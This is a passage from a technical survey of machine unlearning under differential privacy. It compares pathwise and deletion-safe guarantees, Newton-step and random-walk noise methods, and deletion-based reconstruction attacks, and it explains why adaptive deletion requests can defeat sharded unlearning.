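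In the reference, the company trains without the deleted record, gets some model v, and gives both unlearners an empty request. Both return v because they are lazy, so f returns 1. In the actual run, Ā₁ returns (1000w − x)/999 and Ā₂ returns w. These are equal only if w = x, which has probability 0 because the noise is continuous, so f returns 0. Comparing the two outputs therefore distinguishes unlearning from retraining without error. This means that no ε is large enough for any δ below 1, whereas the theorem would give ε′ ≈ 0.44 with δ′ = 0.01.

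The two unlearners can be the same. If an unlearner adds a little fresh noise whenever it deletes a record, two runs on the same model and request give different outputs, but two runs on an empty request still give identical ones. This failure is caused by laziness, the same property that made the chaining theorem for repeated deletions work.

The proof goes wrong where Huang and Canonne write the probability of seeing the outputs y₁, …, y_k together as a product of k separate probabilities, which turns the total privacy loss into a sum of k losses. This requires the outputs to be independent, but they all contain the same noise from A(S). The step is valid if the company trains k models independently and gives each unlearner its own. In the example, the reference would then be two independent noisy means, which are never equal either. But the company would have to pay for k training runs,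 and k models reveal more about everyone in the data than one does.

Even with independent models, the stated δ′ is too small, since the proof ends with δ′ + kδ. With a single unlearner and ε = 0, the theorem as stated would imply that any δ, however large, could be replaced with an arbitrarily small one.

### Newton steps with fresh noise

A valid pathwise guarantee can use the same condition as adaptive composition. Given any list of earlier versions, the next version must have nearly the same distribution as the one retraining would produce after that list. The subtraction rule fails this condition because w₁ and x₂ determine w₂.

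*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* proves its pathwise guarantees in this way. Its models, such as regularised logistic regression, have a number of parameters proportional to the number of records n. After each deletion, the method takes one or more Newton steps, each of which moves the parameters from u to

u − H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retained data, both at u. An iterative solver called conjugate gradient approximates H⁻¹g without inverting H.

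The loss is strongly convex, so a small gradient guarantees that the model is close to the retrained one. The method stops once the gradient is small enough to guarantee a distance of at most τ, a chosen limit. If the gradient is still too large after the permitted number of Newton steps, the method reduces it the rest of the way with gradient descent, which is slower. The company then adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and publishes the result.

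Whatever the earlier versions were, the next one therefore has a parameter of at most τ/σ under Gaussian DP's measure. By the Gaussian composition rule, all T versions together have at most

μ = τ√T/σ.

To keep μ fixed, the company has to increase the noise with the square root of the number of releases. The paper sets σ = 2τ√(2T ln(1/δ))/ε for a pathwise guarantee with ε up to 1. The table shows what this requires for fixed ε and δ, ignoring logarithmic factors:

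| Model the company keeps | Guarantee | Newton steps per deletion | Noise per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free copy (hidden state) | Pointwise | 1 | 1/√n |
| Noise-free copy (hidden state) | Pathwise | 2 | √T/n |
| Published version only | Pointwise | 2 | 1/n |
| Published version only | Pathwise | 3 | √T/n |

One step from the noise-free copy leaves an error of order 1/√n. If T grows in proportion to n, multiplying that error by √T gives noise that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. A second step roughly squares the error, reducing it to 1/n. Without hidden state, each update starts from a noisy model and needs an extra step to remove the noise. The paper also constructs cases where at least one deletion needs the full number of steps, so the step counts can't be reduced in general for this method and these tolerances.

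The step counts hold only with high probability over the data and the noise. The guarantee for the published models doesn't depend on these counts, because the algorithm switches to gradient descent in the remaining cases.

The experiments used logistic regression on synthetic data, with ε = 1, δ = 10^−6 and no hidden state. One experiment had 1,200 records, 300 parameters and 300 deletions. By the paper's formulas, σ was about 0.009 for a pointwise guarantee and 0.15 for a pathwise one, about 17 times as large. In the pathwise setting, two versions of gradient descent needed 125 and 132 times as many arithmetic operations as the Newton method. The data favoured the Newton method because the inputs had 1,000 times as much variance in one direction as in the others, which slows gradient descent. Of 3,000 deletions in ten runs, 14 needed the fallback.

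A second experiment increased the dataset from 600 to 4,800 records and measured how much worse the published models did on new data than models retrained without noise. On average, each doubling of the dataset cut the largest gap in the series by a factor of about 2.7 with pointwise noise and 1.9 with pathwise noise. Models retrained with the same noise did almost as badly, so the noise caused nearly all of the gap and the shortcut in computation caused very little.

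A third experiment tracked the distance to the retrained model, which averaged 2.79 at the start of the 300th deletion in the pathwise setting. One Newton step reduced it to about 0.12, and by the end it was about 0.00002. None of the three experiments included an attack on the series, so they test speed and accuracy but not the guarantee.

### Noise that accumulates

*Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) reduces the noise by carrying it over from one version to the next. It uses Gaussian certifiability, a guarantee that Aaradhya Pandey and co-authors had defined for a single release. For a series, the guarantee requires all the unlearned versions together to meet the Gaussian DP bound with parameter μ when compared with all the retrained versions, which use the same rule for adding noise. The bound must hold for all training datasets except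 a set whose probability tends to zero as n grows.

The number of parameters is fixed here, and the company can delete up to M records before it has to retrain. It computes each version with one Newton step from the original model, so it must keep that model as hidden state, but it can reuse most of the derivatives it has already computed. After m deletions, the error relative to retraining is at most cm², where c is of order 1/n² up to logarithmic factors.

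Suppose the company deletes one record at a time and adds independent noise with variance τ² to each version. Every draw has to hide the full error at that point. By the Gaussian composition rule, the squared losses add up to at most

c²(1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + M⁴)/τ²,

and this must not exceed μ². The sum of fourth powers is about M⁵/5 when M is large, so the variance has to be about c²M⁵/(5μ²). A company that published only one version, after all M deletions, would need c²M⁴/μ². Independent noise therefore needs about M/5 times as much variance as a single release.

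In a random walk, each version instead keeps the noise of the previous one and adds a fresh draw. An observer who already has the previous version learns only from the change to the next one, in which the old noise cancels. The fresh draw therefore only has to hide the change in the error. Kuang and Xia prove that this is at most about

cm² − c(m − 1)² = c(2m − 1).

These changes add up to cM² over all M deletions. Let the variance of each fresh draw be proportional to the change it hides:

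σ_m² = c(2m − 1) · cM²/μ².

The squared loss of version m is then μ²(2m − 1)/M², and these losses sum to μ². The variances add up to c²M⁴/μ², so even the last and noisiest version needs only as much noise as a single release.

The saving depends on having a bound on how much the error changes between versions. Bounding the size of each error is not enough, because two small errors can point in opposite directions. In *Error Accumulation*, for example, each error is known only to be below τ, so it could change by up to 2τ between versions. A random walk would then need a variance of about 4T²τ²/μ², while independent noise needs Tτ²/μ². Kuang and Xia prove that when only the sizes are bounded, independent noise has the smallest worst-case variance of any Gaussian noise whose covariance the company fixes in advance.

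They tested both kinds of noise on synthetic logistic regressions with four parameters and μ = 1, letting the number of deletions grow almost as fast as the dataset. The table gives the largest noise variance in a series, averaged over 100 datasets:

| Records | Deletions | Independent noise | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 46 | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| 128,000 | 1,974 | 0.198 | 0.00056 |

With 1,974 deletions, independent noise had about 355 times the variance. As the datasets grew, the published models moved further from the retrained models under independent noise and closer to them under the random walk. The theory predicts that if M grows like n^γ, the error of the random walk vanishes for every γ below 1, including the 0.9 used in the experiment. The proof for independent noise requires γ below 0.8.

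Kuang and Xia also used records of 30,000 credit card clients to predict who would default on a payment. They trained on 24,000 of the records, using five predictors, and deleted 16 people's records one at a time. The random walk again produced models closer to the retrained ones than independent noise did. A version that adapts the noise to the gradients of the deleted records came closest. The retrained series uses the same adapted noise level, so the guarantee doesn't limit what that level reveals about an unusual record.

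The 16 updates to the credit model took about 5 milliseconds in total, compared with 22 milliseconds for exact retraining. That time saving is too small to be useful to a company, and exact retraining would have met a pathwise guarantee without noise. The difference was larger for the 1,974 deletions from 128,000 records, where the updates took 47 milliseconds and exact retraining took 17 seconds.

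### Versions from before a deletion

Neither guarantee protects anyone from what the original model reveals. In both papers the original model is noise-free, and the certified series starts with the version after the first deletion. Kuang and Xia's random walk starts from the original model in both the unlearned and the retrained series. Because that model is the same in both series, a company could publish it without affecting the comparison, but the comparison would not limit what it reveals.

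If Alice's record is the tenth to be deleted, the reference models retrained for versions one to nine still use it. A pathwise guarantee limits only what the published series reveals beyond what a series of retrained models would reveal, so it doesn't hide her record from someone who has a version from before the deletion.

The Newton experiment with 300 deletions shows how large this gap can be. At the start of the last deletion, the average distance was 2.79. The noise in the previous version would alone give about 2.63, so removing one record must have moved the retrained model by roughly √(2.79² − 2.63²) ≈ 0.9. With noise of 0.15 per parameter, a single version from before that deletion has a μ of about 6 for the deleted record. An observer who knew all the other records could detect that record almost every time, even though the series meets a pathwise guarantee with ε = 1.

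The random walk makes comparisons between versions even more revealing. In Kuang and Xia's largest simulation, the first fresh draw of noise has a standard deviation of about 0.000012. By a rough calculation, removing a typical record moves the parameters by about 0.00007, several times as much, so someone with the original model and the first update could see the effect of the deletion. Independent noise in the same simulation has a standard deviation of 0.44, which would hide that effect. The random walk needs less noise because it hides only the error of the unlearning method, so deleted records lose the incidental protection that the extra noise gave them.

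### Reconstructing records that nobody deleted

Exact retraining meets every pathwise guarantee with ε = δ = 0, because it is the reference for those guarantees. Cohen and colleagues show that it can still expose nearly everyone who stays in the data. Their attacker controls some records, for example through fake accounts, and learns about other people by deleting those records.

A simple version of the attack uses an artificial statistic. Each record is a number from 1 to n. The company counts how often each number occurs and publishes how many of these counts leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes this statistic by at most 1, so the company can publish it once with DP and an error of only about 1/ε.

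Suppose the real people's records are a random half of the numbers, each occurring once, and the attacker controls 3n additional copies of every number. A number then occurs 3n + 1 times if it belongs to a real person and 3n times if not. To learn how many real people have a number in some set Q, the attacker deletes two of his copies of every number in Q. Dividing the number of occurrences by 3 now leaves remainder 2 for numbers in Q that belong to a real person, 1 for other numbers in Q, and 1 or 0 for numbers outside Q. The next published answer is therefore the count he wants.

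If Q is {2, 5, 7} and real people have 5 and 7 but not 2, the answer is 2, plus any noise. The attacker then deletes one more copy of each number in Q, which restores all the remainders, and asks about another set. He has enough copies to ask n questions this way. Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin showed in 2008 that answers to n suitable questions reveal almost all of the records unless the errors are at least of order √n.

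This attack requires about 3n² fake records to learn n/2 real ones. Cohen and colleagues reduce that number by building the list of questions into the task. The number of dummy records in the dataset determines which batch of questions the company has to answer. The attacker controls the dummies and deletes them one at a time, so the company ends up answering every batch. The number of deletions he needs must grow with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

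In this result, the single release satisfies DP with ε and δ both tending to zero, but δ shrinks more slowly than usual. For conventional ε and δ, the number of deletions must grow faster than ln(1/δ)/ε², which is about 14 for ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6. The attack works against every method that answers the task accurately after each deletion, even one that adds fresh noise each time. This agrees with the composition theorems, because every release uses the records of the people who stay, and the privacy losses add up across releases.

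The result rules out any general theorem that the remaining people are protected whenever the company closely imitates retraining. But the task is contrived, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models leak this badly.

### A guarantee for the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that concerns only the people who stay. Let M(D) be the first release from the dataset D, and let M(D, y₁, …, y_j) be the release after the deletion of the records y₁, …, y_j. The algorithm M is k-undeleted-safe if there is a simulator, a random procedure with no other access to D, such that

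Sim(M(D), y₁, …, y_k) and (M(D), M(D, y₁), …, M(D, y₁, …, y_k))

have nearly the same distribution for every dataset and every choice of up to k deleted records. "Nearly the same" can mean (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. If such a simulator exists, the later releases reveal nothing about the remaining people that an observer could not have worked out from the first release and the deleted records.

The subtraction rule meets this definition exactly, because anyone with w and the deleted values can compute every later version. The exact median does not meet it. In the earlier five-value example, the second median was the value of someone who stayed, and no simulator could have computed it from the first median and the deleted value.

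Retraining with fresh noise also fails the strict version of the definition. Each new noisy mean lets observers estimate the retained values more precisely than the first release alone did. After 25 deletions, μ for a person who stays has risen from 0.1 to about 0.5. The new definition and the pathwise guarantee therefore give opposite verdicts in the running example:

| Method | Pathwise guarantee | Undeleted-safe |
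|---|---|---|
| Subtraction rule | No | Yes |
| Retraining with fresh noise | Yes, with ε = δ = 0 | No |

Each conclusion is reasonable given what the definition measures, because the subtraction rule exposes the people whose data is removed and fresh retraining weakens the privacy of the people whose data remains.

For tasks that fail the strict definition, Cohen and colleagues allow the simulator some extra information about the dataset, such as the output of a DP algorithm. The company then has to disclose what the later versions leak. They also suggest that the company avoid the leak by publishing a few totals that are sufficient for the task, once and with DP, and then subtracting each deleted record's contribution from the published totals. For an approximate median, it could publish noisy counts of the values in different ranges and reduce the relevant counts after each deletion. The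 noise in these totals doesn't grow with the number of deletions.

The definition takes the first release as given, however much it reveals. For example, an algorithm that publishes the whole dataset and then removes records on request is undeleted-safe, because the deletions reveal nothing new.

A company that wants to protect both groups can require DP for the whole series of releases. For a running sum, known methods achieve this, but the error must grow at least logarithmically with the number of deletions. For the task in the reconstruction attack, no method can satisfy DP and give accurate answers after every deletion, because the attack needs only accurate answers to succeed.

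## Deletion requests that depend on earlier releases

People often ask for deletion because of something a published model revealed. For example, if security researchers show that a model leaks the records of one group, many members of that group may request deletion at the same time. Most unlearning guarantees so far don't cover such adaptive requests, because they assume that requests don't depend on earlier releases.

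Differential privacy composes even when an analyst chooses queries based on earlier answers, because each mechanism's guarantee holds whatever those answers were. An unlearning guarantee is instead averaged over the learner's randomness, with the deletion request held fixed. A request that depends on the published model also depends on that randomness, so the guarantee no longer applies.

In the noisy-mean example, suppose the true mean is 0.5 and one person asks for deletion only if the published mean w exceeds 0.52. Whenever she asks, the noise z was above 0.02, which is two standard deviations. The subtraction rule keeps that noise, so the new published mean is always more than 0.02 above the mean of the retained values. Retraining with fresh noise would give such a result only 2.3% of the time. At ε = 0, the required δ rises from about 0.0005 for a fixed request to about 0.98 for this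 one.

Gupta and colleagues, the first to study adaptive requests explicitly, note that some methods already handle them. These methods are either deterministic or use only randomness drawn after the request, like the noise that Sekhari and colleagues add at deletion. Gupta and colleagues also list the method of Guo and colleagues, but this seems to be a mistake. That method draws its noise b during training, and anyone who knows the data can compute b from the published model, so a request can depend on b just as it depended on z above.

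### How requests exploit random shards

Gupta and colleagues mainly target SISA, a method that Lucas Bourtoule and co-authors published in 2021. SISA randomly splits the training data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every prediction. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. For fixed requests this is exact unlearning, because the remaining records are still split at random.

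In the counterexample, the dataset contains two copies of every record and SISA uses three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for records in its shard and "unknown" for everything else.

If the two copies of a record are in different shards, two of the three models output its label and the vote is correct. If both copies are in the same shard, "unknown" wins by two votes to one. The published predictions therefore reveal which pairs the random split separated, on average two thirds of them.

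The requester now deletes every record that the vote classified correctly. Only the pairs that share a shard remain, so the updated model misclassifies every remaining record. Full retraining would split the remaining data again and classify about two thirds of the records correctly.

With 30 distinct records, about ten pairs remain. After these deletions, both copies are certain to be together in all ten pairs, whereas a new random split would do this with probability (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049. With a negligible δ, ε must therefore be at least about 11, and the bound grows with the dataset, so no fixed ε works for every size. The company carried out each update correctly, but the requests left a split that was no longer random.

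### What the experiments measured

Real datasets rarely contain exact duplicates, so Gupta and colleagues also tried a lookup table that treats similar images as identical. They used 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones and released only the predicted labels. After 200 or more deletions of correctly classified images, accuracy on the remaining images differed detectably from accuracy after retraining. They chose the accuracy threshold that best separated the two cases, so the false-positive rate is probably higher than the reported 5% significance level.

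Their main experiments used neural networks and published the model for each shard. Networks tend to be overconfident about their own training images, so the requester guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident in the correct label. He then deleted the images he had assigned to the first half of the shards.

The test was whether the models for those shards ended up less accurate on average than the others. After full retraining, this would happen half the time, by symmetry. The table gives 95% confidence intervals from 300 trials, for training without noise and with the largest amount of noise tested.

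| Dataset and number of shards | Shard guessed correctly | Test positive, no noise | Test positive, with noise | Accuracy after deletion, without and with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 30% | 89–95% | 49–60% | 51%, 46% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 66% | 95–99% | 49–61% | 45%, 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 | 25% | 82–90% | 48–59% | 85%, 81% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | 60% | 98–100% | 50–61% | 83%, 76% |
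| MNIST, 6 | 20% | 85–92% | 49–61% | 97%, 91% |
| MNIST, 2 | 54% | 93–98% | 50–61% | 96%, 95% |

The second column is for training without noise. On MNIST with two shards, the requester's guesses were barely better than chance, but over thousands of images they were enough to unbalance the shards.

These results clearly refute exact unlearning, but they are less informative about larger values of ε. Gupta and colleagues' guarantee is one-sided, and an event that happens half the time after retraining can at most double in probability. This test therefore can never show that ε exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

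Gupta and colleagues conclude that modest noise breaks the attack, because all six intervals with noise include 50%. But all six are centred above 50%, at about 55% on average, which would be very unlikely over 1,800 trials if the noise had stopped the attack completely. The noise seems to have weakened the attack enough that the 300 trials behind each interval were too few to detect it.

### Keeping the random choices private

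The fix is to hide the random choices that the requests exploit. Let r = (r₁, …, r_m) be all the independent random choices that the learner and unlearner make. The theorem requires everything the company publishes to be (ε, δ)-DP with respect to r instead of people's records, so that changing one entry of r barely affects the releases.

Their unlearning guarantee has three parameters. α and β play the usual roles of ε and δ, and γ is the probability of an unlucky list of requests for which the guarantee fails. If a method has parameters (α, β, γ) for fixed requests, and ε is at most 1/2 and δ is below ε, then for adaptive requests it has

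(α + ε′, βe^ε′ + √δ′, γ + √δ′),

where, up to constants, ε′ is ε²m + m√(δ/ε) and δ′ is e^(−ε²m) + m√(δ/ε).

The proof starts with post-processing. The requester sees only the releases, so the list of requests u is post-processing of them and is also DP with respect to r. The next step uses max-information, which measures how much more likely a joint event about r and u is than it would be if the two were independent. Ryan Rogers and co-authors proved in 2016 that DP keeps this quantity small. It follows that, for all but a fraction √δ′ of request lists, every event F about the random choices satisfies

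Pr[r ∈ F | u] ≤ e^ε′ · Pr[r ∈ F] + √δ′.

For a given list u, the random choices determine the unlearned model, so "the model falls in B" is one such event F. In the probability on the right, u is fixed, so the guarantee for fixed requests bounds it by e^α times the probability that the retrained model falls in B, plus β. Substituting this bound gives the parameters above.

To apply the theorem to shards, the company draws each of the k shards independently, including every record with probability 1/k. The number of random choices m is then k, and unlearning is exact for fixed requests. The company publishes only noisy majority votes. Every prediction uses up some of the privacy budget for r, and when the budget runs out, the company has to retrain everything. If the total budget is ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−12, and each prediction has ε = 0.01, the budget runs out after 11 predictions.

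The resulting guarantee is also weak, because increasing ε²k makes β and γ smaller but α larger. Reducing β and γ to about 0.01 requires ε²k of about 9.2. Ignoring constants, α is then also about 9.2, which lets an event become 10,000 times as likely. Gupta and colleagues admit that their theorem rarely gives useful parameters in realistic settings. The theorem is valuable because it identifies what the company has to keep private.

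DP for the records does not necessarily hide the random choices. The noisy mean has a good DP guarantee for each person, but someone who knows all the values can work out z from w. Hiding the random choices does not necessarily protect the records either, since an exact count uses no randomness and can still reveal a person's data.

### When other people's requests reveal a record

*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) raises a more fundamental objection, which applies even to full retraining. Suppose a website has two political groups, X and Y, with ten members each. Alice, a controversial figure, joins one of them, and the website publishes exact membership counts of 11 for X and 10 for Y. The ten other members of X see that she has joined and delete their accounts. Alice later deletes hers too.

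The website now publishes counts of 0 and 10. If Alice had joined Y, the final counts would have been 10 and 0. Someone who never saw the first counts, but knows how people feel about Alice, can tell from the final counts which group she joined.

Retraining on the retained data would give exactly the same final counts, so the website meets the unlearning definition with ε = δ = 0. However, Alice's record influenced which data remained. The unlearned model and the retrained model both use those data, so both reveal her choice, and comparing them does not detect the leak.

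Chourasia and Shah prove that this can happen even when each request changes only one record and the requester has seen only one earlier release. In their construction, an observer identifies the record deleted by the i-th request with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is 99.9% for the 13th request. Yet the method counts as exact, even for adaptive requests, under a stricter version of Gupta and colleagues' definition.

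### A reference that never sees the deleted record

Their replacement definition changes the reference. (They replace deleted records instead of removing them, so that the dataset keeps its size.) Let D* be the original dataset with the target record replaced from the start, and let W_i be the model released after the request that deletes this record. For every requester who sees at most p earlier releases, there must be a random procedure π_i such that

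R_q(W_i ‖ π_i(D*)) ≤ ε,

where R_q is the Rényi divergence of order q, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The procedure π_i can take the requester's strategy into account, but neither the target record nor any request that it influenced. The company must also keep no hidden state.

The website fails this test because its final counts would have to be close to the same reference distribution whichever group Alice had joined, and no distribution is close to both (0, 10) and (10, 0). A method that always publishes the same model is useless but passes, which is correct if the aim is only to hide deleted records. Under the definition, an observer's detection rate can exceed their false-alarm rate by at most √(2ε).

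Chourasia and Shah also show how to achieve it. If a method meets the definition with ε_dd for fixed requests, and each release satisfies Rényi DP with ε_dp for the records still in the data, then the method meets the definition for adaptive requests with

ε_dd + p·ε_dp.

In the proof, other people's requests are post-processing of the p releases they saw, so by composition the requests reveal at most p·ε_dp about the target record. With those requests held fixed, the guarantee for fixed requests adds ε_dd.

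The same argument applies to a company that publishes a noisy mean and retrains with fresh noise after each deletion. If people react to ten releases that used Alice's value, each with μ = 0.1, their reactions and the next release together have μ of at most about √10 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32, ignoring the slight shrinking of the dataset. An observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate can then detect her record at most about 9% of the time.

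An unlearning method that meets this definition must give the remaining records some privacy. If one test can tell two datasets apart with an advantage of 0.5 before a deletion, and another can do so with the same advantage afterwards, a requester can use the first test's result to choose which pattern to leave in the data. An observer who runs the second test can then identify the deleted record with an advantage of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

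When a model is trained with noisy gradient steps on a regularised convex loss, the noise needed for DP also removes traces of deleted records. Meeting ε_dd after a deletion takes 4κ·ln(ε_dp/ε_dd) steps, where κ depends on how unevenly the loss curves. If κ = 10 and ε_dd is one tenth of ε_dp, that is about 92 steps, regardless of how many records the request covers.

### Objections to the new definition

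Cohen and colleagues object that the definition rules out simple services such as exact sums and public bulletin boards. Suppose Alice posts a message, and Bob takes his own message down if hers mentions him, while Charlie takes his down if it does not. Alice then deletes her message. The remaining board shows whether Bob or Charlie left, and no reference that lacks Alice's message can reproduce this. (In their version Alice deletes first, but the definition tests the release that follows the target's deletion, so the example works only if she deletes last.)

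The leak is real, so this objection is about what deletion should achieve. A bulletin board cannot prevent people from reacting to a public message, and few users would expect deletion to undo those reactions. For a model trained on medical records, the stricter aim of undoing such effects makes more sense.

Their other objection is that the definition applies to each release separately. A company can therefore satisfy it by publishing a random string z and then z ⊕ x, as in the earlier example, although the two strings together reveal x. Chourasia and Shah leave out attacks that compare releases from before and after a deletion, arguing that the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request. That may be a fair reading of the law, but an observer who kept the first string can still use it to recover x from the second.

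Cohen and colleagues' proposed definition for people whose records remain also has adaptive versions. In the strongest, an attacker chooses which records to control and delete as the attack proceeds. The subtraction rule still satisfies this version, although it fails the comparison with retraining at the start of this section.

### How recent papers handle adaptive requests

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that definitions that exclude adaptive requests remain popular. For example, *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* sets its noise for a fixed dataset and deletion order, even for its pathwise guarantee. Its privacy argument could probably be extended to adaptive requests, since the method checks the error of every update and then adds fresh noise. The number of Newton steps might not carry over, because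 an adaptive requester could pick records that are unusually hard to delete.

Benarroch and colleagues assume that no request depends on a released model. Their rule of merging requests that depend on one another would not help in the website example. Even if the website treated Alice and the ten people who left as a single unit, the choice of which ten left would still reveal the group she joined.

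Kuang and Xia allow deletion requests to depend on earlier releases. After each release, the same policy decides whose data is deleted in both the unlearned series and the retrained series. Each series has its own history, so the policy may choose different people in each. Adaptive composition still applies to the whole series, because the bound on each release holds for any history that both series could have produced.

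This solves the problem Gupta and colleagues found, but not the one Chourasia and Shah found. In the website example, applying the same policy to both series gives identical counts, so the guarantee holds perfectly even though the final counts reveal Alice's group.

| Approach | Covers requests that react to releases | Hides a record that influenced who left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of requests | No | No |
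| Dependent requests merged | No | No |
| Same request policy in both series | Yes | No |
| Reference without the deleted record | Yes | Yes, for each release after the deletion on its own |

### What to check about incoming requests

A company should first check whether people could see any output of the model before they asked for deletion. Both predictions and weights count, since the lookup-table attack used only predicted labels. If all the requests arrived before the first release and nobody inside the company based a request on the model, a guarantee for fixed requests applies.

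Papers define "non-adaptive" differently. Gupta and colleagues use it for requests that are independent of every published model, while Cianfarani and Cohen let a non-adaptive requester see the original model before fixing the list of requests. The attack on shards needs only the first set of predictions, so it is non-adaptive under Cianfarani and Cohen's definition, even though it defeats the guarantee.

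If people did see a release, the next step is to check which random choices are kept from training. Shard assignments, random seeds and noise that the company reuses are all risky. Attacks like the one on shards don't work if every update draws fresh randomness after the request.

Even with fresh randomness, other people's reactions can reveal a record, so the company should look for events that could make many people leave together, such as a published attack, a news story or a decision by an organisation. Cianfarani and Cohen contrast participants in a medical study, who do not know one another, with an authors' guild whose members vote to withdraw their books together. But even strangers can react to the same release, so it is safer to assume that requests are adaptive once a model is public.

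Publishing less often gives people fewer releases to react to, which reduces the term p·ε_dp. But it can also harm users. In one of Cianfarani and Cohen's examples, a company collects deletion requests during a trial period, processes them together and then publishes the final weights. Bob does not ask for deletion because the trial model never repeats his personal information. The final model does repeat it, but by then he can no longer have the model changed.

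Researchers often test unlearning methods by deleting a uniformly random sample, but people's reasons for requesting deletion depend on their data, their social circles and what the model reveals. A method can pass every test on random deletions and still fail when requests depend on the model's outputs, as the sharded method did, so tests should also include requests chosen using those outputs.
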